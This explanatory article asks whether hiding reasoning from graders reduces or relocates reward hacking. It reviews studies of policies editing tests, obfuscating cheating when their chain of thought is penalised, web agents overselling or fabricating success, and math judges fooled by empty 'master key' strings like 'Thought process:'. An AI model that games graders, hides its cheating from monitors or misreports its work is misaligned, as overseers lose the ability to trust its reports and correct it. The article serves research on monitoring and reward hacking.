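# Does hiding a model's reasoning from its graders reduce reward hacking or move it?

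## What graders see and why reasoning is hidden from them

Reward hacking means getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. It has taken a new form with reasoning models, language models that write out their working before they answer. Researchers call this working the chain of thought, or the reasoning. Everything else the model produces (the answer, messages to the user, code, commands to software tools) is its visible output.

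During training, a grader scores the model's work. The grader may be a fixed rule or a set of unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. It may also be a reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, or a judge, a language model instructed to score another model's work. Developers decide whether the grader receives the model's reasoning along with its visible output. Graders that receive the reasoning are reasoning-aware, and the rest are reasoning-blind.

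A grader that reads a model's reasoning may give a bad answer a good score because of that reasoning. Hiding the reasoning prevents this. It is much less clear whether reward hacking then falls or continues in another way, and that depends partly on how the training works.

### The training loop

The model being trained, called the policy, receives a task x, writes reasoning c, and then writes visible output y. A grader then assigns a numerical reward, which is R(x, y) if the grader is reasoning-blind and R(x, c, y) if it is reasoning-aware. An update adjusts the policy's weights to make responses with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely, and the process repeats with new tasks.

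The Chinese company DeepSeek described a very simple version of this loop in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the policy, an early model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 responses. One rule checked the final answer by comparing it with the known solution or running the code against test cases. Another checked that the reasoning was between the right tags. DeepSeek then subtracted the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. A positive result made the whole response more likely, including its reasoning.

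Neither rule depended on the content of the reasoning, yet the reasoning grew steadily longer. The policy began to check its own steps and try alternatives, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Unread but not untouched

Why does a score for the answer alter the working? The policy writes c and y as one stream of tokens (the word fragments from which language models build text), so the probability of a whole response is a product:

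π(c, y | x) = π(c | x) · π(y | x, c)

Training tries to raise the average reward J. That average is the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's probability times its reward. The policy's weights affect the probabilities and leave the scoring rule alone, so the gradient, the direction in which to move the weights to raise J fastest, acts only on the probabilities. The gradient of a probability π equals π times the gradient of log π, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The gradient therefore splits in two:

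∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ∇log π(c | x) ] + E[ R(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x, c) ]

Here E is the average over responses that the policy writes. The first term changes the probability of the reasoning tokens, scaled by the reward for y. Let V(x, c) be the average reward of all the outputs that might follow reasoning c on task x. On average, the first term makes reasoning more likely if its V is above the policy's average reward on that task, and less likely if its V is below it.

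Suppose that on a coding task, a policy plans an honest solution in its reasoning half the time, and this passes the tests 30% of the time. The other half of the time it plans to edit the tests, which works 90% of the time. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average reward is 0.6. Honest attempts average 0.3 below that and cheating attempts 0.3 above, so training makes the policy more likely to write "let's edit the tests" in its reasoning, even though no grader reads it.

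Adding the sentence "I have checked this and it is certainly correct" to the honest plan, without changing the code, leaves V at 0.3 under the blind grader, so the sentence gets no credit. (A single update may reinforce it because the response happened to succeed, but that noise cancels over many samples.) If the tests are replaced with a judge that reads the reasoning and, because of that sentence, accepts the same code 60% of the time, V doubles and training favours the sentence. A blind grader removes the credit a passage gets from being read, while leaving the credit it gets through the outputs it leads to.

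### Designs in use

Few training pipelines hide the reasoning from every grader or show it to every grader. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a helpfulness grader that scored only the final summary, to minimise "interference with the underlying reasoning process", and a safety grader that scored the entire response. DeepSeek also rewarded the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language, because the policy tended to mix English and Chinese. This reward is also reasoning-aware, though a simple word count leaves little room for persuasion.

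OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) describes a better-known mixture. The company started with a reasoning model trained for helpfulness without any safety data. It put the relevant safety rules in the model's prompt, collected responses, and then deleted the rules from the prompt, so the reasoning in the responses cited rules that were no longer there. A reward model with access to the rules filtered these examples. OpenAI then used them for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts, so the model learned the reasoning as well as the answers. Reinforcement learning followed, with the same reward model supplying a reward.

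OpenAI's summary does not specify whether the reward model read the reasoning in that last stage. According to BlueDot, which offers AI courses, the reward model saw only prompts and final responses. BlueDot's explanation is that penalising a model for "bad thoughts" can teach it to leave them out of its reasoning while still taking the bad actions. OpenAI made the same argument more generally three months later. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommended against applying strong optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of the company's most capable class of models, so that the reasoning would stay useful for monitoring.

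By BlueDot's account, then, imitation had already shaped the model's reasoning before deliberative alignment used a grader that couldn't see it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) write in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that this kind of fine-tuning could introduce reasoning that is harder to monitor, and that later reinforcement learning could strengthen it.

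Another reason to hide reasoning, unrelated to persuasion or concealment, is that graders misread drafts. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares three rewards for training question-answering models. In the first, an evaluator split the full reasoning into separate factual claims and checked each one. In the second, it checked only the final answer. In the third, the model wrote a short summary of its reasoning for the evaluator to check. Scoring the full reasoning was expensive and gave inconsistent results. The researchers suspect that the evaluator treated tentative steps as final errors, even though the model went on to correct them. They chose the summary, which keeps the evaluator from grading drafts but also gives the model a text to write specifically for its grader.

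Some researchers still want the grader to read the reasoning as well as the response. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that an outcome reward may give too little credit to a good habit of thought when it doesn't improve a particular response. The paper proposes scoring the quality of the thinking against a checklist, then subtracting whatever part of that score the outcome reward already predicts. This is a form of process supervision, which rewards the steps a model takes to reach a result, whereas outcome supervision rewards only the result. A grader that can't see the reasoning can't score it this way.

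### The argument in four claims

The case for hiding the reasoning runs together several claims that need different kinds of evidence:

1. Text that the grader cannot read cannot persuade it.
2. Any remaining hacks must therefore sit in visible outputs, including actions.
3. Hacks there are easier to find.
4. Reasoning that earns no reward of its own stays candid.

The claim that unread text cannot persuade a grader is close to a logical truth, because rewriting the reasoning c does not change the reward R(x, y) if x and y stay fixed. In practice, a software error might still pass the reasoning to the grader, or the policy might put its persuasive text into the visible output. It is more useful to measure how much persuasion there was to remove, by scoring the same responses with and without their reasoning. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*,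 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests dividing the average difference between the two graders' rewards by the standard deviation of reward over training. Small effects are hard to detect this way. Redwood thinks it plausible that two blind graders with slightly different instructions would disagree 3% of the time, which would obscure a 1% effect of reading the reasoning. If the gap really is zero, the claim is still true, but hiding the reasoning has not reduced persuasion.

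The same algebra shows that any remaining hacks must sit in the visible output. If the reward depends only on the task and the visible output, nothing else in the response can win it. If swapping in different reasoning changed the reward, the grader would not be blind to the reasoning. But the plan for the hack may still sit in the reasoning, and an exploit in the output need not look like one. Baker and colleagues found their policy writing stubs, placeholder functions with no real content, wherever the tests covered the code poorly. That exploit is visible in the output as missing code.

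Whether such hacks are easy to find is an empirical question, and the answer depends on who is looking. A deleted test leaves a trace in a file, but finding a passage that persuaded a judge to give a higher score requires a second scoring. The claim that these hacks are easy to find therefore looks reasonable to me as a default for coding, but less so for an essay or a long proof, where a wrong output can look much like a right one. The natural test is to count how many known hacks a monitor finds from visible outputs alone. (A monitor is a model or person that reads a policy's work to find misbehaviour and need not affect its reward.) When Baker and colleagues ran such a comparison on coding agents, the monitor caught far more hacks when it could also read the reasoning. So a developer who hides reasoning from the grader will still want a monitor to read it, and how easily hacks are found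 will depend largely on whether the model keeps reasoning candidly.

Candour in this sense can be measured by how often a policy's reasoning mentions the cheating when it cheats. Baker and colleagues found that policies trained with no penalty on their reasoning often stated outright that they planned to cheat. When the researchers penalised reasoning that a monitor flagged, the policy cheated somewhat less, but the monitor, which read only the reasoning, missed nearly all the cheating that remained.

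Penalising only a model's output can still change its reasoning. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on puzzles and penalised certain content only where it appeared in the visible output. In one set-up, the model had to submit an answer to a checking program, but the researchers had altered the correct answer so that honest work always failed. The model could pass only by reading the answer in the program's code or tampering with the program. When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, it almost vanished from the reasoning too, but the model kept reading the answer from a variable of that name. They then replaced the phrase penalty with a judge that penalised explanations that talked about reading the code. The judge saw neither the commands nor the reasoning,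 but the reasoning still came to mention reading the code less.

This effect, called feedback spillover, has two proposed mechanisms, and both fit the gradient formula. In conditional spillover, reasoning that mentions the cheating makes the output more likely to mention it too. That output loses reward, so V falls for that reasoning. In parametric spillover, the same weights produce both texts, so a habit that training teaches in the output carries over to the reasoning. Training one model for the reasoning and another for the output is a partial remedy. In the "ground truth" experiment, it brought back some of the phrase in 5 of 10 runs.

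The alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in reply that the hack needed little or no reasoning, that the only task could be passed only by cheating, and that the researchers had designed the reward to cause obfuscation. The runs with the judge's penalty also passed 11 percentage points less often, which Shah read as a possible sign that such rewards are not competitive. lukemarks accepted the caveats but reported a run four times as long in which the judge penalized the reasoning even less and the pass rate recovered to 87%. This is a toy result, but it is enough to refute the absolute form of the claim. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that spillover does more damage to monitoring than small amounts of accidental grading of the reasoning. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), it is unclear whether spillover could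 go further and produce encoded reasoning, whose meaning a reader cannot recover.

A model may leave a hack out of its written reasoning even without pressure to hide it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) uses a hypothetical coding example to sort hacks by how much written reasoning they need. Hard-coding the expected results of a simple test needs none. On a harder task, the model may need to write to discover that it cannot succeed honestly, but still not need to write down its plan to cheat. It has to write down the plan only when the hack itself is complicated.

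### A fall in hacking, or a move

Hacking has relocated if the same amount continues through a different part of the response after one route closes. To distinguish this from a real fall in hacking, researchers need two training runs with the same starting model, tasks and amount of training, one with an aware grader and one with a blind grader. They also need a measure of hacking that does not depend on either grader. For their coding tasks, Baker and colleagues undid the policy's changes to the tests, ran the original tests again, and counted a solution as a cheat if it had passed before but now failed.

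It also matters whether a hack works through the reasoning or the visible output. A hacked response that loses its reward once the grader can't see the reasoning relied on that reasoning, while one that keeps its reward needed only the visible output. The invented counts below, per 100 responses, show how the outcomes differ. The relocated share is the rise in hacks through visible output, divided by the number that went through the reasoning before it was hidden.

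| Training run | Hacks through reasoning | Hacks through visible output | Total | Relocated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware grader | 20 | 10 | 30 | n/a |
| Blind grader, hacking falls | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| Blind grader, some hacking relocates | 0 | 16 | 16 | 30% |
| Blind grader, full relocation | 0 | 30 | 30 | 100% |

Rescoring old responses without their reasoning can fill in only the first row. It shows which hacks a blind grader would have rejected, but not what the policy would have learned to do instead. Finding that out requires training the policy again.

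Counting only the hacks that a monitor catches is a worse mistake. In the run where Baker and colleagues penalised suspicious reasoning, this count would have shown cheating almost disappearing. The model was still cheating through the same code edits as before, but it no longer described the cheating in its reasoning. This is obfuscation, which can happen with or without relocation.

Three questions connect any documented case of reward hacking to this argument:

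1. What did the grader see? The answer has to come from the set-up of the training or evaluation, since a grader that a developer describes as scoring "the response" may or may not receive the reasoning.
2. Where did the exploit sit? The place that matters is the text or action that won the reward, which may be far from the place where the policy planned it.
3. Would hiding the reasoning have removed it? If the exploit sat in visible output, no. If it sat in the reasoning, yes for those responses, and for the policy as a whole only if a second training run shows that the hacking did not come back by another route.

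## Web-agent judges misled by the agent's own reasoning

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser. At each step it looks at the page, writes some brief reasoning, and then clicks, types or scrolls. Few web tasks have anything like a unit test, so developers often ask a judge whether the agent succeeded, and many of these judges read the agent's reasoning along with its actions and screenshots. Web agents are therefore useful for measuring how much reasoning sways a judge, because researchers can change the reasoning, keep everything else the same, and see whether the verdict changes.

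*Gaming the Judge* (2026), a paper from the University of Michigan, LG AI Research and the University of Illinois, uses 800 trajectories (full records of what an agent saw, wrote and did) from 659 web tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the reasoning in failed trajectories one step at a time, using only what the agent had seen up to that step. Nine judges that could read images then scored both versions. Since the actions and screenshots were the same in both, a reliable judge should have given the same verdict.

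Of the five kinds of rewriting, two changed only the style, making the agent sound either confident or careful and reflective. The other three changed the content by inventing progress, blaming problems on the website, or quietly redefining the task so that the agent's actions seemed to satisfy it.

### Changing only the reasoning

In one task, the agent had to find a hot-spring package in Beppu, Japan, with breakfast and dinner, from March 30 to April 2, 2025. It clicked March 31 as the check-in date, although it had originally reasoned at that step that it needed to select March 30. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the mismatch and failed the trajectory. In the rewritten reasoning, the agent claimed to have "successfully selected March 30, 2025" and later described both dates as perfectly set. The click on March 31 was still in the record, but Gemini passed the trajectory,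 writing that the agent had found a package for the requested stay.

The judge saw everything, including the agent's reasoning. The exploit was entirely in that reasoning, so hiding it from the judge would have removed the exploit.

A rewrite could succeed without containing a lie that the judge could have checked. Another agent had to list cruises through the Suez Canal and their durations. It clicked around one cruise operator's site, found nothing and reported that. Gemini failed it, partly for clicking on irrelevant links. When the rewritten reasoning presented the same clicks as a systematic review of the whole site, Gemini accepted the absence of any cruises as a valid result. Comparing the reasoning with the screenshots would not have settled this case, because the rewrite mainly changed the apparent purpose of the clicks.

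*Gaming the Judge* reports how much the false-positive rate, the share of failed trajectories that a judge accepts as successes, rises after rewriting. It also reports the judgment flip rate, which is the share of initially rejected failures that the judge accepts after rewriting.

The published accuracy figures imply that 440 of the 800 trajectories were successes and 360 were failures. With the original reasoning, GPT-4o accepted 105 of the failures, a false-positive rate of 29.2%. With invented progress in the reasoning, the rate rose by 27.3 percentage points, to about 56%. GPT-4o now accepted about 107 of the 255 failures it had correctly rejected, a flip rate of 41.8%. The total number of accepted failures rose by only about 98, which means that GPT-4o also rejected a few failures it had previously accepted.

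The paper's figure for how much rewriting can inflate false-positive rates, "by up to 90%", is a relative increase. GPT-4o's rate rose by 27.3 points, which is 93.8% of its starting rate. Relative increases can make a good judge look worse than a bad one if the good judge's starting rate is low. The rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose by 117%, but that was a rise of 7.5 points from 6.4%, and it still accepted only about 14% of failures. Invented progress added 20 to 30 percentage points to the rates of GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, a small open model. A confident style alone typically added 5 to 10 points, and a reflective style added less.

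A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of how well it resisted invented claims of progress. GLM-4.1V and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost the same F1 score, which combines the share of successes a judge finds with the share of its acceptances that are correct. Yet invented progress hurt GLM-4.1V's performance about three times as much as Claude Sonnet 4's. GPT-4o's false-positive rate still rose by 17.5 points when written captions replaced the screenshots, so difficulty reading images doesn't fully explain the effect.

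Researchers arranged all of this rewriting, and no agent learned to do it in training. The paper's pilot comes a little closer to an agent persuading a judge by itself. The researchers ran two agents built on GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks, telling one to report problems plainly and the other to sound expert and treat anything unexpected as minor. The two agents succeeded about equally often, but the judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 points (GLM-4.1V) and 22.9 points (GPT-4o). Some of that overestimate would probably exist without the confident style, since GPT-4o accepts many failures anyway. The instruction may also have changed what the agent did, which is why the main experiment kept the actions fixed.

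The "reasoning" in the pilot was a set of fields that the agent had to fill in before each action, including an assessment of its previous step. A developer could just as easily call these fields progress notes and show them to the grader as visible output, so hiding the reasoning only helps if the developer treats them as reasoning.

### Warning the judge or removing the reasoning

A simple defence is to tell the judge not to trust the agent blindly and to base its verdict on the actions and screenshots. This warning reduced the rise caused by invented progress from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for both o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. It helped Pixtral-12B, one of the weaker judges, very little (36 to 32 points).

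*Gaming the Judge* also tested a version of WebJudge, a method from *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) that lists a task's key requirements and then checks each one. This helped some judges, but less consistently. The original WebJudge doesn't use the agent's reasoning, but the tested version must have received it, because otherwise rewriting the reasoning could have had no effect.

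Taking a majority vote over more judgments also gave limited protection. Increasing the number of votes from 4 to 32 reduced GPT-4o's rise under invented progress from nearly 93% to about 84%. These are almost certainly relative increases too, since they are in line with GPT-4o's 93.8%, and adding that many percentage points to a 29% starting rate would exceed 100%.

*Gaming the Judge* tested removing the reasoning altogether from the original trajectories. Most judges got worse. They recognised fewer of the real successes, with o4-mini losing up to 13 points, and the share of their acceptances that were correct barely improved. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helps judges interpret the actions, and that removing it makes them stricter but not more discerning. For example, a click on an unlabelled button is hard to assess without knowing what the agent was trying to do.

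Whether the protection outweighs that loss in training depends on the gap between how often real successes earn a reward and how often failures do. For o4-mini, this gap can be roughly estimated from the published figures. The last row below assumes that removing the reasoning left the share of correct acceptances unchanged.

| What o4-mini reads | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
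| Original reasoning | 80% | 6% | 74 points |
| Invented progress in the failures | 80% | 14% | 66 points |
| No reasoning | about 67% | about 5% | about 62 points |

On these numbers, hiding the reasoning hurts o4-mini's judging slightly more than this particular manipulation does. For GPT-4o, however, invented progress shrinks the gap from 62 points to 35. Even if GPT-4o lost 13 points of recall (the share of real successes it accepts) when it stopped seeing the reasoning, its gap would still be about 54. So hiding the reasoning looks much better for judges that are easily misled than for those that aren't.

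The comparison is probably too favorable to reasoning-aware judges, though. The rewriter followed five fixed recipes without feedback from the judge, while a policy in training would get feedback on every response and could keep whatever worked. On the other hand, all nine judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to fool this way.

### Misleading reasoning that nobody rewrote

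Agents also mislead judges without any help. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, collected 1,302 trajectories from four models on five sets of web tasks and had experts label them. They then compared 12 judges with the experts. None of the judges had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the trajectories that any of them accepted were really failures. (This is not the same as a false-positive rate, which is a share of the failures.)

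Two of their examples involve the agent's reasoning. In one, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row, but wrote in its reasoning that it had the right one, and the judge agreed. In the other, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim and passed the trajectory. The first agent seems to have misread the page. A judge that relies on the agent's account will accept honest mistakes as well as false claims, so hiding the reasoning could help even where there is no reward hacking.

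Lù and colleagues do not count how many wrong verdicts came from misleading reasoning, and some of their other examples had different causes. In one, the task was to buy a cereal, and the judge passed the agent even though it told the user only that it had found the cereal. The judge would have had the same visible evidence of failure without the agent's reasoning.

*Gaming the Judge* took 300 of its trajectories and their labels from AgentRewardBench. GPT-5 labelled the other 500, after a check in which it agreed with a human annotator on all 50 tasks. But the figures published for weaker labellers imply that only two or four of those 50 were successes, so the check tested GPT-5's ability to spot failures much more than its ability to spot successes.

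The human labels are open to some doubt too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 30 trajectories that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled successful and, by their own guidelines, counted 8 as failures. Some of the labelled successes that judges missed without the reasoning may therefore have been failures, so the true loss from hiding it could be smaller than 13 points.

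### The same claim in the final message

An agent whose reasoning is hidden from the judge can still write "I have booked the correct dates" in its final message. *Gaming the Judge* can't show how well such claims would work, because the experiment kept the agent's final answer fixed and did not train any agents. However, some web judges already ignore the reasoning and read the final message, so there is some evidence about the effect of these claims.

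The judge for WebVoyager, a widely used set of web tasks, sees the screenshots and the final message but not the reasoning. Xue and colleagues found that agents' final messages often contained invented claims, which led to worse verdicts, so they designed WebJudge to use neither the reasoning nor the final message. Rosset and colleagues later tested both judges and their own Universal Verifier against human labels on two sets of trajectories. The Universal Verifier reads the final message but gives screenshots priority over anything the agent claims.

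| Judge | Reads final message | False-positive rate, original model | False-positive rate, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge | Yes | 45% and 60% | 10% and 28% |
| WebJudge | No | 22% and 40% | 7% and 26% |
| Universal Verifier | Yes | n/a | 1% and 8% |

The original versions ran on different models, and most of the difference between them disappears when both use GPT-5.2, so that difference is weak evidence that the final message does much harm. The stronger model also made both judges reject more real successes. The Universal Verifier does best while still reading the final message. It differs from the others in many ways, including a separate list of criteria for each task, so its result can't be attributed entirely to the priority it gives to screenshots. Still, a judge can evidently read an agent's claims without being misled by most of them.

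*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines the final message more directly, using 9,876 trajectories from tau2-bench. In this benchmark, agents handle simulated customer-service requests and a program checks the resulting state of the environment. An airline agent might tell a customer that it has processed a refund when the database has no record of one. Such false claims appeared in 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where a simulated user can check the state independently.

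Judges gave completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 points higher to trajectories with confident closing language, whether or not the agent had succeeded. *Gaming the Judge* found much the same weakness, but a grader that cannot see the agent's reasoning would normally still see this closing language.

Advani tried hiding the final message as well, and also tried removing everything the agent had written, so that the judge saw only the user's requests and the results from the agent's tools. Neither change made any of the five judges good at telling false successes from real ones. The best score in any condition was 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

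On AppWorld, a set of tasks in which agents operate personal apps and write no closing message, the best judge scored 0.54. The judges tended to treat longer and more complex sequences of actions as a sign of success. Without a closing message, they had one less misleading cue, but they still didn't check whether the agent had changed what it was supposed to change.

### How often agents oversell their work

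In real use, false claims of success in visible messages are common. *SWE-chat* is a public dataset of thousands of sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the AI research organisation Transluce, used a judge to look for overselling in these sessions and in Transluce's own. An agent oversells when its messages would lead a reasonable user to believe that the work is more complete, or better tested, than the record supports.

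Transluce found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of 3,627 of its own. Most of it was fairly mild. Severe cases, which had serious consequences or were especially blatant, made up 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's.

In a mild case, an agent listed a new link in a website's sidebar under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. In a severe case, a broken tool returned sixteen empty replies to questions meant for the user. The agent made up an answer to each, saved the answers as the user's decisions and presented a summary of them.

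A second study of SWE-chat found a similar figure using a different method. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 work reports against records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. They also examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated success. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to the wrong place, so the requested update never arrived.

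An agent can make most of these claims without intending to deceive. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test of agents that repair faulty computer systems, includes an experiment in which a hidden process restored a database fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault, each time after a test that briefly succeeded before the fault returned. A judge that rewards confident reports would still reinforce these false ones.

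None of these studies compares agents trained with and without graders that see the reasoning, so they can't show that hiding the reasoning makes overselling more common. They do show that agents already make the same sort of false claim in their visible messages that fooled judges when it appeared in the reasoning, so a policy could oversell there without learning a new behavior.

These claims are at least easier to check than reasoning. In *Incident-Arena*, checks of the system's actual state rejected all 11 false reports. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report and the record of the work that preceded it. The model caught 60% of unfaithful claims when simply asked to find any, and 87%, with fewer false alarms, when it worked through specific types of discrepancy.

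The judge still needs to see the agent's actions and their results. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in otherwise correct runs by a simulated support desk. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged. The same model, told to check each step, found all of them and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. Hiding the agent's reasoning from a grader is much safer than hiding what the agent did and what happened as a result.

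Some systems have already learned to vouch for their own work in visible output. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what a tool will return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised the scores its judge gave them without making them more accurate. They also cite SALMON, a training method whose assistant began adding notes that described its answers as helpful or perfect. SALMON's developers responded by adding a rule against the assistant judging its own performance.

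## Mathematics judges that accept empty answers

During training on mathematics problems, policies have learned to fool their judges, often with text that contains no mathematics. This differs from the web-agent experiments, where researchers introduced the misleading text and no agent learned to write it.

Most training problems in mathematics have a single known answer, but rule-based checkers miss correct answers that a model writes in an unexpected form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three popular checkers on the output of a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on a harder set of problems they recognised only 78% of the correct answers. Many developers therefore show a judge the reference answer and ask whether the policy's answer matches it.

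### A policy that stopped solving problems

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, gave each response from the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, a reward of 1 or 0. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions, and it answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:". Most of the other responses were similar openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

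The judge received the question, the reference answer and the policy's whole response, including any working. The paper doesn't include the prompt from this run, but in the template that Zhao and colleagues later used to test judges, the response appears under the heading "Solution Process". Under that template, the judge must compare only the final answer with the reference and reject anything unclear or incomplete. It should therefore reject a response that says only "Thought Process:", which is incomplete and has no final answer to match the reference.

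Hiding the reasoning would probably not have stopped the policy from reward hacking in this run, even though the exploit looks like the beginning of some reasoning. If the policy had written "Thought Process:" in a separate section that the judge couldn't see, the judge would have had an empty answer to grade, and judges accept those too. When the whole response was a single blank space, Qwen2.5-72B accepted it on 89% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on 70% of those in MATH, a harder set. The policy could also have written "Thought Process:" in its answer, where the judge would still have seen it.

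### Which judges the strings fool

Zhao and colleagues tested ten such strings, which they call master keys, on five sets of problems. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark. The other six were openers such as "Thought process:", "Solution" and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of the strings answers a problem, so it is a false positive whenever a judge accepts one.

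| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for any string and problem set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The averages understate how exploitable a judge can be, because a policy needs only one string that works. General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to check answers, rejected most of the strings almost every time but accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of problems from the AIME competition.

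Qwen2.5-72B accepted the strings about five times as often as the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. They tested this by removing the question from the judge's prompt. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The questions in that set are open-ended, and a judge often needs to see them to tell whether two answers mean the same thing. Hiding part of a judge's input can therefore work very well, but the part hidden in this test was the question rather than the model's reasoning.

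Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts had inconsistent effects. It cut Qwen2.5-72B's average rate on a mixed set of subjects from 51.4% to 5.3%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%.

### Training judges on truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues propose including some empty answers in the judge's training data. They started with 160,000 graded responses that an earlier project had used to train a judge called Multi-sub RM. They then sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini answer them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each answer. A typical example is "we need to find the mode, median, and average." They labelled all of these sentences as wrong answers, added them to the original data, and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined set. They call the new judges Master-RMs.

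Both judges rejected the ten test strings almost every time, even though those strings did not appear in the added data. The judges also did not become too strict. On 500 ordinary responses, Master-RM-7B agreed with human graders about as well as Multi-sub RM did.

Ordinary training as a judge, rather than the truncated answers, probably explains most of Master-RM-7B's improvement. Master-RM-7B and Multi-sub RM both started from Qwen2.5-7B, which accepted the strings 12.6% of the time. Multi-sub RM was trained without truncated answers and accepted the strings only 1.1% of the time. The truncated answers mattered most on NaturalReasoning, where they reduced the rate from 5.2% to 0.7%. Prompt wording may also explain some of the gap with Qwen2.5-7B, because the specialised judges used their own templates. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on judges, reports that changing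 the prompt template alone can shift a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

A fixed list of strings is also easier for a judge to withstand than a policy that keeps trying new ones. Zhao and colleagues searched a large collection of sentences for phrases similar to their master keys and quickly found more that worked. "Let's do this step by step." fooled GPT-4o on half the problems in GSM8K.

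### Which loophole a policy finds

A developer can know which strings fool a judge without knowing which of them a policy will learn to use. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, one judge accepted many empty answers in tests, but the policy trained against it never exploited this. A second policy, trained against a more accurate judge that was fine-tuned from the first, did learn to hack its judge.

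Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a simple explanation. Training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They call the first rate the policy's propensity, and multiply the two to get the exploit's exposure:

exposure = propensity × false-positive rate

Their policy generated 256 responses per training step, so multiplying this product by 256 gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. All exposures below are in that unit.

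The study's 36 main runs trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, for 300 steps on problems with whole-number answers. Each run's only reward came from one of seven judges, while a rule-based checker recorded whether the answers were correct. The researchers tracked 14 patterns, including a lone "{", the word "True", "Thought process:", bare claims that the answer is correct, and fake system notices telling the judge to say yes.

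On its own, the policy wrote these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses, so even a judge that accepted everything would have given an exposure below 0.03. The researchers therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by exploit strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three starting policies so that a pattern rare in one was common in another. Three control runs without planted strings produced no hacking.

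The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once the share of test responses that used it successfully had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 of the 36 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest propensity in only 2. They had recorded every exposure before training began.

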